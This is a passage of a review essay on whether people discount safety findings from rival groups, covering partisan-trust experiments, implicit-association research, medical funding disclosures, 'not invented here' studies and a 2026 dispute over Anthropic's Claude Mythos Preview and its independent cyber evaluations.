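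The task also measured whom people rewarded rather than what they believed. Participants had no reason to doubt the grades, so those who passed over the better student may have accepted that he was better. The task is therefore more like awarding a research prize or grant than deciding whether a safety result is true. And because rewarding one student meant passing over the other, it couldn't show whether participants were favouring their own side or punishing the other side.

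### Giving money and trusting people with it

Two games from experimental economics help with both problems. In the *dictator game*, a player receives $10 and decides how much to give to a second player, who can do nothing in return. She gains nothing by giving, so if she gives less to members of one group than another, the difference reflects how she feels about them. In the *trust game*, the experimenter triples whatever the first player gives, and the second player can then send some of it back, so how much she gives also depends on whether she expects the other player to be fair.

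Iyengar and Westwood had 814 people play four rounds of one of these games and told them the second player's race and party, among other details. In the dictator game, Democrats and Republicans both gave 68 cents more to members of their own party than to members of the other party. In the trust game, Democrats gave 63 cents more to their own party and Republicans 24 cents more. The second player's race made a difference of less than 10 cents in either game, which could easily be due to chance.

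In another experiment, with 1,252 people, some descriptions left out the second player's party. The table shows how much more or less people gave when they knew the party, compared with this neutral baseline.

| Second player | Dictator game | Trust game |
|---|---|---|
| Own party | +$0.67 | +$0.30 |
| Opposing party | −$0.63 | −$0.63 |

Iyengar and Westwood conclude that hostility to the other side matters more than favouritism towards one's own. This is true of their trust game, where the penalty for opponents was about twice the bonus for one's own side, but in their dictator game the two were almost equal. Players penalised opponents in both games, which Javdani and Chang did not find among economists overall.

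Discounting depends more on distrust than on dislike, and the games provide less evidence about distrust. The gap between the parties was narrower in the trust game ($0.93) than in the dictator game ($1.30), whereas we might expect it to be wider if partisans both disliked their opponents and expected them to keep the money. One possible reason is that personal feelings matter less when people invest money than when they give it away. A reader deciding whether to rely on a safety result is in a similar position to an investor, because she loses something if she wrongly dismisses it.

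These are also averages for whole parties, so they don't show whether the people who felt most hostile gave opponents the least. We would need to know that to predict discounting from hostility.

### Do reaction times predict what people do?

Much of the research on whether implicit measures predict behaviour concerns race. It faces a basic difficulty, which is that people's scores change from one occasion to the next. Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues (2021), in *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test*, report that when people take the test twice, their two scores have an average correlation of 0.50. They say this is good enough to compare groups but not to judge an individual from one score. Repeating the test helps. If r is the correlation between two single tests, a standard formula predicts the reliability of an average of k tests:

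reliability = k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

With r = 0.5, averaging two tests gives a reliability of 0.67, and averaging eight gives 0.89. Greenwald and colleagues cite data in which the average of eight tests did reach 0.89.

*Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* (Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues, 2013) combined 298 correlations between people's scores on the Implicit Association Test and measures of how they treated or judged members of other racial and ethnic groups. The average correlation was 0.14. Asking people about their attitudes predicted this almost as well, with an average correlation of 0.12. A correlation of 0.14 is weak. If the scores were unrelated to discrimination, 50% of the people in the top half of scorers would also be in the half who discriminate most. With a correlation of 0.14, about 54% would be.

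In 2009, defenders of the test had reported a higher average correlation for race, 0.24. Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek (2015), in *Statistically Small Effects of the Implicit Association Test*, argue that the two reviews differ mainly because Oswald and colleagues included correlations that nobody had reason to expect. For example, a test of whether people prefer white to black people need not predict whether they think a black student is better at sport than at schoolwork. The 100 correlations that were identical in both reviews averaged 0.26, while 52 that the earlier review would have excluded averaged 0.03.

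This is a fair objection, since a test should predict only what it is supposed to measure. But the earlier review often relied on the original researchers to say which correlations they expected. If some of them formed those expectations after seeing the data, the test would look better than it is.

Greenwald and colleagues also argue that small effects matter when they affect many people, or the same person many times. A slight bias among thousands of reviewers could harm a rival's reputation even if no single review were very unfair. Oswald and colleagues replied in *Using the IAT to Predict Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* that IAT scores are "not good predictors" of discrimination, however one analyses the data.

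Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Greenwald and Nosek were officers of Project Implicit, a non-profit that develops such tests, while Oswald, Mitchell and Philip Tetlock were consultants for a company that provides services related to legal uses of social science. Readers might therefore give most weight to the point on which they agree, that the correlation is positive but small.

Later research has not made it much larger. Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues (2018) reviewed the evidence again and found that studies regularly ignored measurement error. This matters because noise hides part of any real relationship:

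observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the behavioural measure)

If the test's reliability is 0.5 and the measure of behaviour is perfect, an observed correlation of 0.14 implies a true correlation of about 0.20. But this correction doesn't help predict a particular person's behaviour, because the prediction has to use the noisy score. Replication Index, a blog critical of the test, reports an average correlation of only 0.097 in this later research, before any such correction.

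A correlation also wouldn't show that the associations cause the behaviour. If they did, changing people's scores should change what they do. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) combined 492 studies of ways to shift scores on implicit measures, with 87,418 participants. Many of the methods shifted scores, though usually only a little. Their effects on behaviour were trivial, and the changes in scores did not explain those effects. Most of the studies tested brief, one-off treatments, so longer programmes might do more. Still, a laboratory whose staff improved their scores after a training course would have little reason to think they had become fairer readers.

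Other critics doubt whether the brief test measures associations at all. In *No Measure Is Perfect, but Some Measures Can be Quite Useful*, Greenwald and Sriram discuss an argument that the only way to show that it does is to create or strengthen associations experimentally and check that the scores follow. They reply that this undervalues evidence from correlations. Nosek and colleagues, who include the test's inventors, report that the brief test had the best average rank among seven indirect measures judged on 29 criteria, just ahead of the full version.

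The test also works better in politics than on race. Scores on the political version had an average correlation of 0.56 with people's accounts of how they had voted, how they planned to vote and similar matters. But people will usually say how they vote if asked, so the test adds little. It would be most useful for attitudes that people hide, and the best-studied of those are attitudes about race.

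### Measuring the discount itself

Because hostility is such an uncertain guide, it is better to measure discounting directly where possible. One way is to see how far people change an estimate when they receive someone else's. Psychologists call this the *weight on advice*:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a researcher guesses that a new model cheats on 20% of a set of programming tasks. A rival laboratory reports that it cheated on 60%, and she revises her estimate to 30%. Her weight on advice is the fraction of the gap between her guess and the report that she closed, which is (30 − 20)/(60 − 20), or 0.25. It would be 0 if she had ignored the report and 1 if she had adopted its figure. If similar researchers give the same report an average weight of 0.5 when they see it under a neutral name and 0.25 when they see it under the rival's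 name, attributing the report to the rival has halved its influence.

A weight below 1 isn't necessarily unfair, because her first estimate may also contain useful information. If the errors in the two estimates are independent and neither source leans one way, the best weight is

best weight = (her typical error)² / [(her typical error)² + (the source's typical error)²]

She should give a report a weight of 0.5 if she thinks it is as accurate as her own guess, and 0.2 if she expects its typical error to be twice as large as hers. Her actual weight of 0.25 would be reasonable if she thought the rival's typical error was about 1.7 times her own. An experimenter could therefore express her distrust as an estimate of the rival's accuracy and compare it with the laboratory's record.

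The experimenter could also vary the quality of the report, for instance by basing it on 50 or 5,000 trials. A reader who ignores quality in a rival's work would give both versions the same weight. But the weight is undefined when the advice matches the reader's first estimate, and erratic when the two are close. Someone who moves from 58% to 62% after reading a report of 60% gets a weight of 2. An average weight of 0.25 could mean either that everyone moved a quarter of the way or that half the readers moved halfway and the rest didn't move.

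In 2019, Joseph Marks and colleagues tested whether political disagreement affects how people use advice on a task unrelated to politics. Participants learned about other people's political opinions and saw how well they sorted geometric shapes into categories. They then chose whose advice to see when sorting shapes themselves, with a reward for correct answers. They tended to choose people who shared their politics, because they wrongly believed that these people were better at the task. Advice from these people also influenced them more, even when they had good reason not to favor it. The results held in a second group of participants.

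This experiment is stronger evidence of unwarranted discounting than the studies of hostility. Participants saw the advisers' records, and political opinions are a poor guide to someone's skill with shapes, whereas a reader who distrusts a real laboratory might know something about its work that the experimenter doesn't. The result resembles Weatherall and O'Connor's model, in which disagreement on one question leads to mistrust on another. But the participants had to learn several people's records in a short session, so they may have relied on politics partly because they couldn't remember who had done well. Researchers who can look up a laboratory's record might do better.

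The economist Michael Thaler approached the identification problem differently in *The Fake News Effect*. He asked Americans factual questions on subjects such as crime, immigration and climate change. For each question, they gave a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then saw a message saying either that the true answer was higher than their number or that it was lower. The message was equally likely to come from a source whose messages were always true or one whose messages were always false, and participants earned more if they correctly judged which source it was.

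An unbiased participant should learn nothing about the source from such a message. Suppose it says that the answer is higher than her guess. The honest source would send this message if the answer is higher, and the lying source would send it if the answer is lower. She gives each possibility a 50% chance, so the likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.5, or 1, and she should still think the two sources equally likely. This holds whatever she believed about crime or climate change beforehand, provided her guess really was the middle of her beliefs.

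Thaler's participants instead tended to trust messages that suited their politics more than messages that didn't. Their earlier beliefs could not easily explain this, because the design cancelled them out. Some participants may have given guesses that differed from their real beliefs, for example by rounding, but those errors would have to lean in a political direction to produce the result.

The experiment measured a conclusion effect rather than a source effect, but its design could still be useful for studying commercial rivalry. Employees of one AI company could estimate how often a competitor's model helps with dangerous requests, then see a message saying that the true rate is higher or lower than their estimate. If they find the message more believable when it makes the competitor look bad, and people with no stake in either company don't, their employer's interests are a likely reason.

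### Adapting the tests to AI research groups

Marks, Thaler, and Iyengar and Westwood did not study specialists judging work in their own field. The reaction-time test would be the easiest of their methods to give to AI researchers. A version about two companies could replace the party symbols with the companies' logos and product names and keep the same pleasant and unpleasant words. But such a test could easily fail to meet several conditions listed in the guide by Greenwald and colleagues.

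Participants must know both groups well and be able to sort the items easily. People respond slowly to unfamiliar items, which can look like dislike in their scores. A newcomer who has barely heard of a small laboratory might therefore seem hostile to it. Unfamiliarity would be less of a problem for the best-known companies than for the "AI safety" and "AI ethics" camps. Many researchers work in both fields, so their names would be hard to assign to one camp. Greenwald and colleagues recommend a pilot study to find items that people can sort in about 600 to 800 milliseconds with fewer than 10% errors.

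The items should also differ in only one important way. If one company's logo were brightly coloured and the other's black, participants could sort by colour without thinking about the companies. The pleasant and unpleasant words should be unrelated to the groups' subject matter. "Catastrophe" would be a bad choice for a test about the safety camp, because people associate it with the camp's subject whether or not they like its members.

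A greater difficulty is that a person can like a laboratory without trusting its results. Replacing "good" and "bad" with "reliable" and "unreliable" might not make the test measure trust, because "reliable" is also a compliment. Participants could still treat the task as sorting good words from bad ones, and the test would again measure liking. Greenwald and colleagues suggest contrasting traits that are equally positive, such as "rigorous" and "inventive". A person who quickly links a rival with "inventive" and her own laboratory with "rigorous" might doubt the rival's methods, or she might just admire its creativity.

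The study would also need about 400 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.14 between scores and discounting, the size found in the research on race. Researchers who recognised the test might try to control their scores, and some would refuse to take part if they thought their employer could see the results.

The scholarship task would take more work to adapt but would address discounting more directly. Researchers could act as judges for a prize and choose between summaries of two safety results, each labelled with the judge's own laboratory, a rival or a neutral group of similar prestige. Other specialists would first rate the quality of the summaries without seeing any names. Some pairs would have to differ greatly in quality, because otherwise judges who applied a large fixed penalty to rivals would make the same choices as judges who ignored quality. Asking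 judges to rate each summary as well as choose a winner would also help to distinguish these two kinds of judge.

A small research field creates problems that a study of voters doesn't have. Judges may already know the results, or guess from the method which laboratory produced them. False labels could also mislead people about real work if the experimenters didn't correct them afterwards. Experimenters could keep the labels true by using unpublished papers with authors from two laboratories and showing each judge only one affiliation. Huber and colleagues did something similar when they showed reviewers the name of only one of a paper's two authors. However, few papers may have authors from rival laboratories, and those laboratories may be on unusually good terms.

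A prize would also bring back the problem that judges can withhold a reward from work they believe. A researcher might vote against a competitor's result because the publicity would help the competitor win customers. To measure belief, the experimenter could ask judges how likely each result is to hold up in an independent repeat of the study, arrange some of those repeats, and pay judges for accurate predictions. A judge who believed a rival's result would then expect to earn less by pretending to doubt it.

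## Do companies and professionals discount findings from commercial competitors?

An employee of an AI company may have two reasons to doubt a competitor's safety result. The first is that the competitor makes money if people believe it. That is a reason for anyone to be careful, and it should apply to results from every company, including her own. The second is that the competitor is her employer's rival, so this distrust should appear only in readers whose employer competes with the source.

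Suppose outsiders rate a report 70 out of 100 under a university's name and 60 under a company's name, while the company's competitors rate it 70 and 45. Ten points of the competitors' 25-point penalty are caution that everybody shows. The other 15 are specific to competitors and could come from rivalry or from inside knowledge of how the company works. Medical researchers have measured the shared caution many times, but their experiments don't measure the extra penalty from competitors because the readers were doctors, who don't compete with drug companies.

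### How doctors read company-funded trials

*A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues, 2012) varied the quality of research and its funding independently. Of 503 American specialists in internal medicine invited, 269 took part. Each read three abstracts about trials of invented drugs for high cholesterol, diabetes and angina.

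All the trials reported benefits of similar size, but their designs were rigorous, middling or weak. Some abstracts didn't mention funding, some listed the National Institutes of Health (the US government's medical research agency) as the funder, and some listed a large drug company and disclosed the lead author's financial ties to it. Each doctor saw each level of rigour once and each kind of funding once.

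The results are odds ratios. A ratio of 0.68 means the odds of a favourable answer were 32% lower than in the comparison group.

| Comparison | What the doctors judged | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Company funding, compared with no mention of funding | Rigour of the trial | 0.63 |
| Company funding, compared with no mention of funding | Confidence in the results | 0.71 |
| Company funding, compared with no mention of funding | Willingness to prescribe | 0.68 |
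| Company funding, compared with government funding | Willingness to prescribe | 0.52 |
| Weak design, compared with middling | Willingness to prescribe | 0.64 |
| Rigorous design, compared with middling | Willingness to prescribe | 3.07 |

The medical news site MDedge overstated the effect by reporting the odds ratio of 0.68 as doctors being 32% less likely to prescribe. If half the doctors would prescribe a drug when the abstract didn't mention funding, the odds are 1 to 1. Multiplying by 0.68 lowers the odds to 0.68 to 1, which means about 40% would prescribe, a fall of about one-fifth.

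Unlike the economists in Javdani and Chang's survey, these doctors rated company-funded trials lower than trials with no funder listed. The table also implies that government funding raised the odds of prescribing by a factor of about 1.3, so only part of the gap between company and government funding was a penalty for company funding. The true penalty may be larger than the one measured, because companies pay for many drug trials and some doctors may have assumed that a company had paid for the unlabelled ones.

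The doctors discounted company-funded trials but still took their quality into account. Naming a company as the funder lowered the odds of prescribing about as much as weakening a middling design did, but a rigorous design more than made up for it. The odds of prescribing after a rigorous company-funded trial were about 2.1 times (3.07 × 0.68) the odds after a middling trial that didn't mention funding. Kesselheim and colleagues also reported that scepticism about company funding affected rigorous and weak trials similarly, so in terms of the rating model, the doctors applied something close to a fixed penalty.

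The evidence that the penalty was the same at every level of rigor is weaker, because 269 doctors each read only three abstracts, so each of the 27 versions was read only about 30 times. Judging roughly by the published margins of error, the odds ratio for company funding would have had to differ by a factor of about two between rigorous and weak trials for the difference to be statistically significant.

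It is also unclear whether doctors should discount all company-funded trials by the same amount. Kesselheim and colleagues argue that funding should matter less when a trial is well controlled, because the sponsor has less room to influence the result. They worry that too much scepticism could keep useful treatments from patients. David Gorski, a surgeon who discussed the experiment on the blog Science-Based Medicine, replies that even when a trial is well designed, a company can still choose which results to report. He thinks the doctors' level of suspicion was about right, or slightly too high. Both arguments are sound, and which matters more depends on whether companies distort results mainly during a trial or afterwards.

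The setting may have exaggerated the doctors' caution. *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a post on the blog of NEJM, which published the experiment, says the participants knew that the trials were invented and that the study was about funding disclosures. The invitation, as Gorski quotes it, mentioned only a study of how doctors decide what to prescribe. But a doctor who reads three abstracts with three different funding notes can probably guess the purpose, and looking sceptical about a drug that doesn't exist has no consequences.

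### Real abstracts and real citations

Two later trials found no clear effect of disclosure. In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014) used abstracts from 75 real company-funded trials that all favoured the new drug. They hid the drug names and replaced the authors' names. Each of 354 French general practitioners read one abstract and rated their confidence in its conclusion from 0 to 10.

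Compared with abstracts that disclosed nothing, average confidence was 0.2 points higher for abstracts that named the company that had paid, and 0.4 points lower for those that also listed the authors' ties to the company. Chance could easily explain either difference.

This result is consistent with the American one. Kesselheim and colleagues' odds ratio of 0.71 for confidence converts to about 0.19 standard deviations, or roughly half a point on the French scale. Scores for the comparable French abstracts, which disclosed both funding and personal ties, were 0.4 points lower, with a margin of error from 1.3 points lower to 0.4 points higher. Buffel du Vaure and colleagues designed the French trial to detect an effect of half a standard deviation, more than twice the American effect, so their result is good evidence against a large penalty but not against a modest one.

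A 2019 trial with Dutch psychiatrists, *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, also found no link between disclosed company funding and how reliable or relevant they considered a trial of an invented antipsychotic. They expressed much more distrust of drug companies in general than of the abstract they read, which is another reason not to assume that people who distrust companies discount their findings. The psychiatrists were more critical when the trial reported that the drug worked, whoever had funded it, and those with more scientific experience found the trial less credible. Those who met with sales representatives or received money from drug companies found it more credible, perhaps because these contacts led them to trust companies, or because they already trusted companies and so accepted the contacts.

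Citations show how medical researchers treat industry-linked work in practice. *Do Conflict of Interests Disclosures Work?* (Leuz, Malani and colleagues, 2023) covers more than 17,000 articles that seven medical journals published between 1988 and 2008. Articles whose authors disclosed financial ties to industry had over two and a half times as many citations as the rest. This is more likely because companies seek out the best researchers and pay for the most important studies than because readers prefer authors with a conflict of interest.

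To remove this effect, Leuz and colleagues compared citations to the same article over time. Many journals tightened their disclosure rules around 2001 and 2002, so some authors disclosed a tie for the first time in a new article. The team compared an older article by the same author, which had disclosed nothing, with an older article by a similar author who still had no tie to report. After the disclosure, citations to the disclosing author's older article fell by up to 7% on average. The fall was greater for review articles, which leave more room for opinion, and for lesser-known researchers.

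The older article hadn't changed, so its quality can't explain the fall in citations. Readers seem to have become warier of the author. But an author who starts working with a company may also attend fewer academic conferences or change subject, and colleagues would then cite the earlier work less even if they trusted it as much as before. Leuz and colleagues also mention an emergency medicine study by Leslie John and colleagues, in which telling peer reviewers about authors' conflicts of interest did not affect their reviews.

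The research suggests that professionals discount work with a commercial interest behind it slightly or moderately, and sometimes not at all. Some discount is warranted, given how often sponsored trials favour the sponsor. The pattern may not hold in computing, where Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin found that reviewers who could see authors' names were more favourable to papers from top companies than those who could not.

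### What "not invented here" means

Most research on how companies treat competitors' knowledge comes from management studies, where "not invented here" is a common name for a group's reluctance to use outside ideas. Such a group believes that it knows its subject best and that its competitors are too far behind to teach it anything. If this attitude were common in AI companies, each would undervalue the others' safety results even without hostility.

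Researchers usually trace the evidence to Ralph Katz and Thomas Allen's *Investigating the Not Invented Here (NIH) syndrome* (1982). An earlier version, *An Empirical Test of the Not Invented Here (NIH) Syndrome* (1980), describes the work in detail. Katz and Allen studied 50 project teams in the research laboratory of a large American corporation. On one random day a week for 15 weeks, the laboratory's engineers and scientists listed everyone they had talked to about work. Nine managers rated the performance of the projects they knew on a scale from 1 to 7.

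| Average time members had spent on the project | Average performance |
|---|---|
| Under 1.5 years | 4.29 |
| 1.5 to 2.4 years | 4.89 |
| 2.5 to 3.4 years | 4.87 |
| 3.5 to 4.9 years | 4.82 |
| 5 years or more | 4.07 |

Katz and Allen described the rise and fall with a curve:

performance = 4.89 × T^0.27 × e^(−0.10T)

T is the average number of years that members had spent on the project. The term T^0.27 grows as people learn to work together, quickly at first and then more slowly. The term e^(−0.10T) shrinks by about a tenth each year and represents whatever makes teams worse over time. The curve peaks where the two effects balance, at 0.27/0.10, or 2.7 years. The members' age did not explain the decline.

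Among the 30 teams whose members had worked together for an average of at least 2.5 years, the longer-standing ones talked less to professionals outside the company (correlation −0.32). This fits the idea that they had stopped listening to outsiders. But their members also talked less to each other (correlation −0.39), although Katz and Allen had expected them to talk more as they came to rely on their own expertise. These teams may just have settled into a routine.

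Lost contact with outside professionals also did not explain the decline in performance among product development teams. Their performance was more closely related to how much they talked to other parts of the company, such as marketing and manufacturing.

Katz and Allen didn't ask the engineers what they thought of outside ideas or give them any to judge. They counted outside contacts with universities, consultants, professional societies, suppliers and customers, but had no category for competitors. The study is therefore good evidence that teams in one laboratory performed worse and became more isolated over time, but not that anyone discounted a competitor's findings.

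David Antons and Frank Piller made a similar criticism of the whole field in a 2015 review. They defined "not invented here" as a negative attitude towards knowledge from an external source, and argued that researchers had mostly inferred the attitude from behaviour without examining it. In 2017 they and colleagues developed a questionnaire and a reaction-time test that measure the attitude more directly. But the reaction-time test has the difficulties of any implicit measure, and an engineer's general view of outside knowledge may not match her view of one competitor's report.

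### When managers prefer a competitor's idea

Other researchers have found the opposite of "not invented here". Menon and Pfeffer (2003), in *Valuing Internal vs. External Knowledge*, studied Fresh Choice, an American chain of salad restaurants, before and after it bought a small competitor called Zoopa. While the two companies competed, Fresh Choice's managers admired Zoopa and copied its roast chicken and pizza, the look of its restaurants and a programme for hiring friendlier staff. One executive told the board that the purchase would bring in the ideas of "really bright, creative people".

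After Fresh Choice bought Zoopa in 1997, its managers could learn anything they liked from Zoopa, but they lost interest and concentrated on cutting Zoopa's costs. One manager who had joined from Zoopa got a reputation for being burnt out. Within three months, all three of Zoopa's general managers had left.

In a second case, scientists at the printer company Xerox began work in the mid-1990s on Documents.com, a service for printing, summarising and translating documents over the internet. They were about three years ahead of outside competitors, but executives called the project an "ugly baby" and had cut off its funding by 1999. When a young company called Impresse offered something similar, Xerox sent two managers to find out whether to work with the company or buy it.

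Menon and Pfeffer give two explanations. The first is that colleagues compete for promotion, so a manager who adopts a colleague's idea loses status by admitting that a direct rival had the better one, whereas a manager who adopts another company's idea seems alert to the market. The second is that people see a colleague's project up close, with all its faults, but see a competitor's only as a finished product.

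They tested the first explanation with 110 business students, who imagined running a hotel chain and assessing two managers with similar results. One manager had introduced services from another hotel in the same chain, and the other had introduced services from a leading competitor. The students rated the manager who learned from the competitor as more creative (4.6 against 3.8 on a seven-point scale) and more competent (5.1 against 4.3), and gave that manager a larger average bonus ($57 against $42). An ambitious manager would therefore have reason to look for ideas at a competitor even if she thought her colleagues' ideas were just as good.

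The two cases are less convincing than the survey, because new evidence could explain both changes of mind. After the purchase, Fresh Choice's managers discovered that Zoopa wasted food and had high costs, which would have lowered an impartial buyer's opinion of it too. By the time Xerox became interested in Impresse, investors had valued the company highly and other firms had adopted the idea, so there was better reason to believe it would sell. Menon and Pfeffer call the research exploratory.

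In *Tainted Knowledge vs. Tempting Knowledge*, Menon, Thompson and Choi (2006) asked people to write about a rival in their own company or in another one, rate how it made them feel, and decide how much time and money to spend learning from the rival. The more threatened people felt by a colleague, the more they avoided the colleague's knowledge, but those who felt more threatened by an outside rival wanted the rival's knowledge more.

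*Tainted Knowledge vs. Tempting Knowledge* proposes that people feel using a colleague's idea makes them a "follower" and lowers their standing against a direct competitor. Participants expected to lose more status by using an internal rival's idea, and valued the idea less as a result.

In the last study, some participants first wrote a few sentences about a quality they valued in themselves. This made them more open to colleagues' ideas and less eager for outsiders' ideas, according to *Tainted Knowledge vs. Tempting Knowledge*, a summary from Menon's business school, Chicago Booth. The result supports the explanation because changing how secure people felt changed both reactions in the direction the explanation predicts. However, the participants in these surveys were business students, and most of what they judged was on paper.

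These studies are evidence against the view that companies ignore their competitors' work. They don't show that people treat competitors fairly, because they compared competitors with colleagues rather than with neutral outsiders. Suppose a manager would spend 10 hours studying an idea from a colleague, 20 if it came from a competitor and 30 if it came from an unknown company in another industry. She would favor the competitor over her colleague but still spend 10 hours less on the competitor's idea than on the outsider's.

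### From business ideas to safety findings

Menon and colleagues measured whether people would use ideas whose value was not in dispute. A reader of a safety result first has to decide whether it is true, and may study a competitor's report closely without believing it. Menon and colleagues would count the time that reader spent looking for mistakes as time spent learning.

Some safety results, however, are similar to business ideas. If a competitor publishes an inexpensive way to stop a chatbot from helping with cyberattacks, another company can copy it to protect its customers and avoid a scandal. The engineer who brings in the method may get credit for keeping up with the market. The preference for outsiders' ideas should carry over most readily to results like these, and a company might even take a competitor's method more seriously than the same proposal from its own safety team.

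A report of a danger is different, because believing it can oblige a company to spend money or delay a product. Suppose a competitor reports that a common training method leaves models open to misuse. A second company has used the method and thinks there is a 15% chance that its new model has the flaw. Fixing the flaw would mean a delay costing $10 million. Leaving it would cause $200 million of harm, of which the company would have to pay $40 million. The company should act if

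probability of the flaw × harm avoided > cost of the fix

If the company counts all the harm, a fix is worthwhile when the probability is above 10/200, or 5%. If it counts only the harm it pays for, the fix is worthwhile above 10/40, or 25%. At 15%, a company that considers only its own costs will release the model unchanged, even though it has given the report the same weight an impartial reader would. Competition makes this more likely, because delay costs more when customers may go elsewhere. Failure to act on a rival's warning is therefore poor evidence that anyone discounted it.

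However, motivated discounting could follow. An executive who wants to release the model may not want to believe that she is exposing other people to a risk worth fixing. If she persuades herself that the chance of a flaw is 3% instead of 15%, she can release it with a clear conscience. But a warning from a university would cost the company just as much, so this would be a conclusion effect rather than a reaction to the competitor's name. Some extra doubt about a competitor's warning could also be warranted, since the competitor gains if her product is late.

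Concern for status could also lead AI safety teams to discount outsiders' findings. A team that accepts a competitor's warning about a model it has already approved is admitting that it missed something, which a manager who copies a competitor's hotel service is not, and its members may lose standing with their own colleagues. The distinction between internal and external rivals is also less clear in AI research, because people move often between companies and compete for credit across the whole field. A researcher may therefore compare herself with someone at another laboratory much as a Fresh Choice manager did with a new colleague from Zoopa.

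An experiment could separate these possibilities by independently varying who wrote a warning and how long the fix would take. Engineers at AI companies would read the same warning from either a competitor or a neutral company of similar prestige, and learn that the fix would take either two days or three months. They would estimate the chance that their own model has the flaw, then say what their company should do. If they believe the warning less when the fix takes three months, whichever company wrote it, they are reacting to the work it would require. If they doubt the competitor more even when the fix takes two days, the source matters as well. Giving the same test to university researchers, who have no product to delay, would show how much of that doubt is ordinary caution about a company with something to sell.

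## How have AI companies and camps treated each other's safety results?

No one has yet run that experiment on engineers at AI companies, so the evidence comes from how executives, campaigners and researchers have publicly reacted to each other's findings. To judge whether a reaction was discounting, we need to know what the source claimed, why the critic gave it less weight, what independent evidence later showed, and whether the critic used the result anyway.

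This record overrepresents disputes, because journalists report them more often than agreement. Suppose a company's staff read 200 safety results from competitors in a year, accept 150, quietly ignore 45 and attack five in interviews. Only the five would make the news, so readers would miss most of the discounting and all 150 results the staff accepted. The reported cases can show what discounting looks like in this field, but we can't use them to estimate how common it is.

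### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public, because it was too good at finding security flaws in software. It set up Project Glasswing so that a few organisations could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Eleven organisations got access, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and JPMorgan Chase, according to HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe*, a Romanian report based on a Business Insider article.

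Later that month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "fear-based marketing" on the podcast Core Memory. He compared Anthropic to someone who announces that he has built a bomb and is about to drop it, then offers to sell a $100 million shelter to customers he picks. Altman said that some people had long wanted to keep AI in the hands of a smaller group, and that fear was probably the most effective way to justify that.

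Anthropic had publicised both its finding that the model could discover and exploit security flaws and its decision to withhold the model. With his comparison, Altman attacked the publicity and the motive behind it. He disputed the decision only in part, saying in the same interview that some safety worries were legitimate and that very dangerous models would need different kinds of release, although OpenAI would lean towards wider access. In HotNews.ro's account, he gave no reason to think that the finding was false.

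On a strict definition, then, Altman did not discount a safety result, but his remarks may have led listeners to discount it. If Anthropic profits from sounding dangerous, it might have announced an alarming finding whether or not it had a good one. The probability of that is q in the earlier formula. It is fair to raise this possibility because Anthropic has a product to sell, and equally fair to note that Altman was competing for the same customers.

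The Italian article *Sam Altman accusa Anthropic*, in Punto Informatico, adds that Altman had himself signed a public statement about the risk of human extinction and asked Congress to regulate AI. He may hold competitors to a stricter standard than himself, or his views may have changed. In either case, he could have been right or wrong about Mythos.

People outside the two companies had similar doubts. In the essay *The Myth, the Mythos and the Man* (On my Om, 2026), the technology writer Om Malik uses the model's name as his evidence. In ancient Greek, a *mythos* was a story that people accepted without checking. Malik argues that Anthropic wanted the public to accept its warnings the same way, without asking to see the safety tests.

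### What the independent tests found

Within about a week of the announcement, the UK's AI Security Institute had checked Mythos's abilities and reported two kinds of test in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In the first, the model had to break into a computer system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded in 73% of the expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of those tasks before April 2025.

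The second kind was a simulated attack on a company's network. It took 32 steps, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it, and the institute estimated that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish, and did so in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Mythos did not finish a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment, but it got stuck on the ordinary computing part, so the failure is only weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial machinery.

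No one was defending these simulated networks, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, poorly defended systems once it had been given access to the network, but the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. There were also only ten attempts, so three successes would be unsurprising if the model's true success rate were anywhere between about 11% and 60%.

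Two writers drew different conclusions from the same results, and both were right because they addressed different claims. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, wrote that the results supported Anthropic's claims about the model's skill at finding security flaws. Tom Quinn, a technology journalist, wrote about the larger danger that Anthropic had inferred from that skill, and said it was still unclear whether the model was a fundamental threat.

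In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos, which finished the company network in six of ten attempts and the industrial simulation in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The rise from three successes to six on the company network could easily be luck, but no model had finished the industrial simulation before.

The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Both Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then went well beyond even the faster trend. So Anthropic's finding held up, and the performance of OpenAI's own model was consistent with it.

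An independent test makes trust in the company matter much less. In the earlier example, a reader who trusts the company completely is 89% confident after its announcement, and one who trusts it halfway is 63% confident, a gap of 26 points. If a separate institute that both readers trust gets the same result from its own test, and this multiplies each reader's odds by 8, their confidence rises to 98% and 93%, and the gap shrinks to about five points. Anyone who still rejected the finding in May would have needed an objection to the institute's tests, not just doubts about Anthropic's marketing.

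Malik published his essay in June, after both rounds of tests. His complaint is overstated as a criticism of the main finding. It is stronger as a criticism of access, because the institute could test the model only with Anthropic's permission, and ordinary security researchers couldn't repeat the work.

### OpenAI's restrictions on its own model

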